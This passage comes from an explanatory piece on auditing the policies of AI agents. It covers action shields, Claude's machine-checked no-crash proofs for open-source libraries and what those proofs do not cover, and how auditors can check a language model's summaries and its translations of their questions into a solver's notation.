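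Combining several situations into one end point simplifies such a tree without making it less safe, as long as that end point allows only the actions that are safe in all of them. The robot then has fewer choices but no new dangerous ones. Situations with no safe action in common have to stay separate.

The shield protects only against the harms it was built to prevent. A shield that checks refunds over 500 will not stop a customer from collecting 450 every week. Like a proof, the shield also depends on an accurate model of the environment.

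### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Machine checking began to take much less effort in 2026, at least for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

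The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Software turned the tests into exact statements, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size could cause a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

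Nobody has to read the proofs line by line. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI that wrote the proof makes things up.

People do have to understand what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they show each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, and they don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use. A library that decodes images could return the wrong picture every time without violating the property that was proved.

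Trying to prove the property was useful in itself, because Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A firm could check a rule-based policy in the same way, but it might have to do more work first. The fuzz tests already existed, and almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, whereas a shop has to decide for itself which refunds it should never make.

### Using a language model as a reading aid

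A language model can find the rules relevant to a case, explain them in plain words, suggest test cases and translate an auditor's question into a solver's notation. It is most useful when the auditor can check its answers. If it flags a rule as faulty, it should give a situation in which the policy goes wrong, so the auditor can run the policy on it. If its answer is that the refund agent never pays more than 500 to a customer with an earlier refund, a solver can find any counterexample.

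Asking for a proof may also improve the review. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when they had to construct proofs about the code. This was the company's experience with its own code, not a controlled comparison.

A summary is harder to check. An auditor might read a two-page description of a policy with 6,200 rules and feel that they understand it, but the description will leave out most of the exceptions. Like a tree distilled from a network, it may also differ from the original. People may not be able to follow a policy even if a language model can explain it fluently. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Bashir and colleagues to measure how interpretable a policy is by the perplexity of a language model that explains it. Perplexity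 measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a low score shows that the model found the explanation predictable, not that an auditor would understand the policy.

The translation into a solver's notation can also go wrong. If the model leaves out a condition, the solver may correctly prove a property that the auditor never asked about. The auditor can reduce this risk by listing a few situations that the property should allow and a few it should forbid, and checking the translation against them. For the refund agent, the forbidden situations should include a refund of 800 for a returned item when the customer has an older account and an earlier refund. If the translated property allows that refund, the auditor knows the translation is wrong before relying on any proof.
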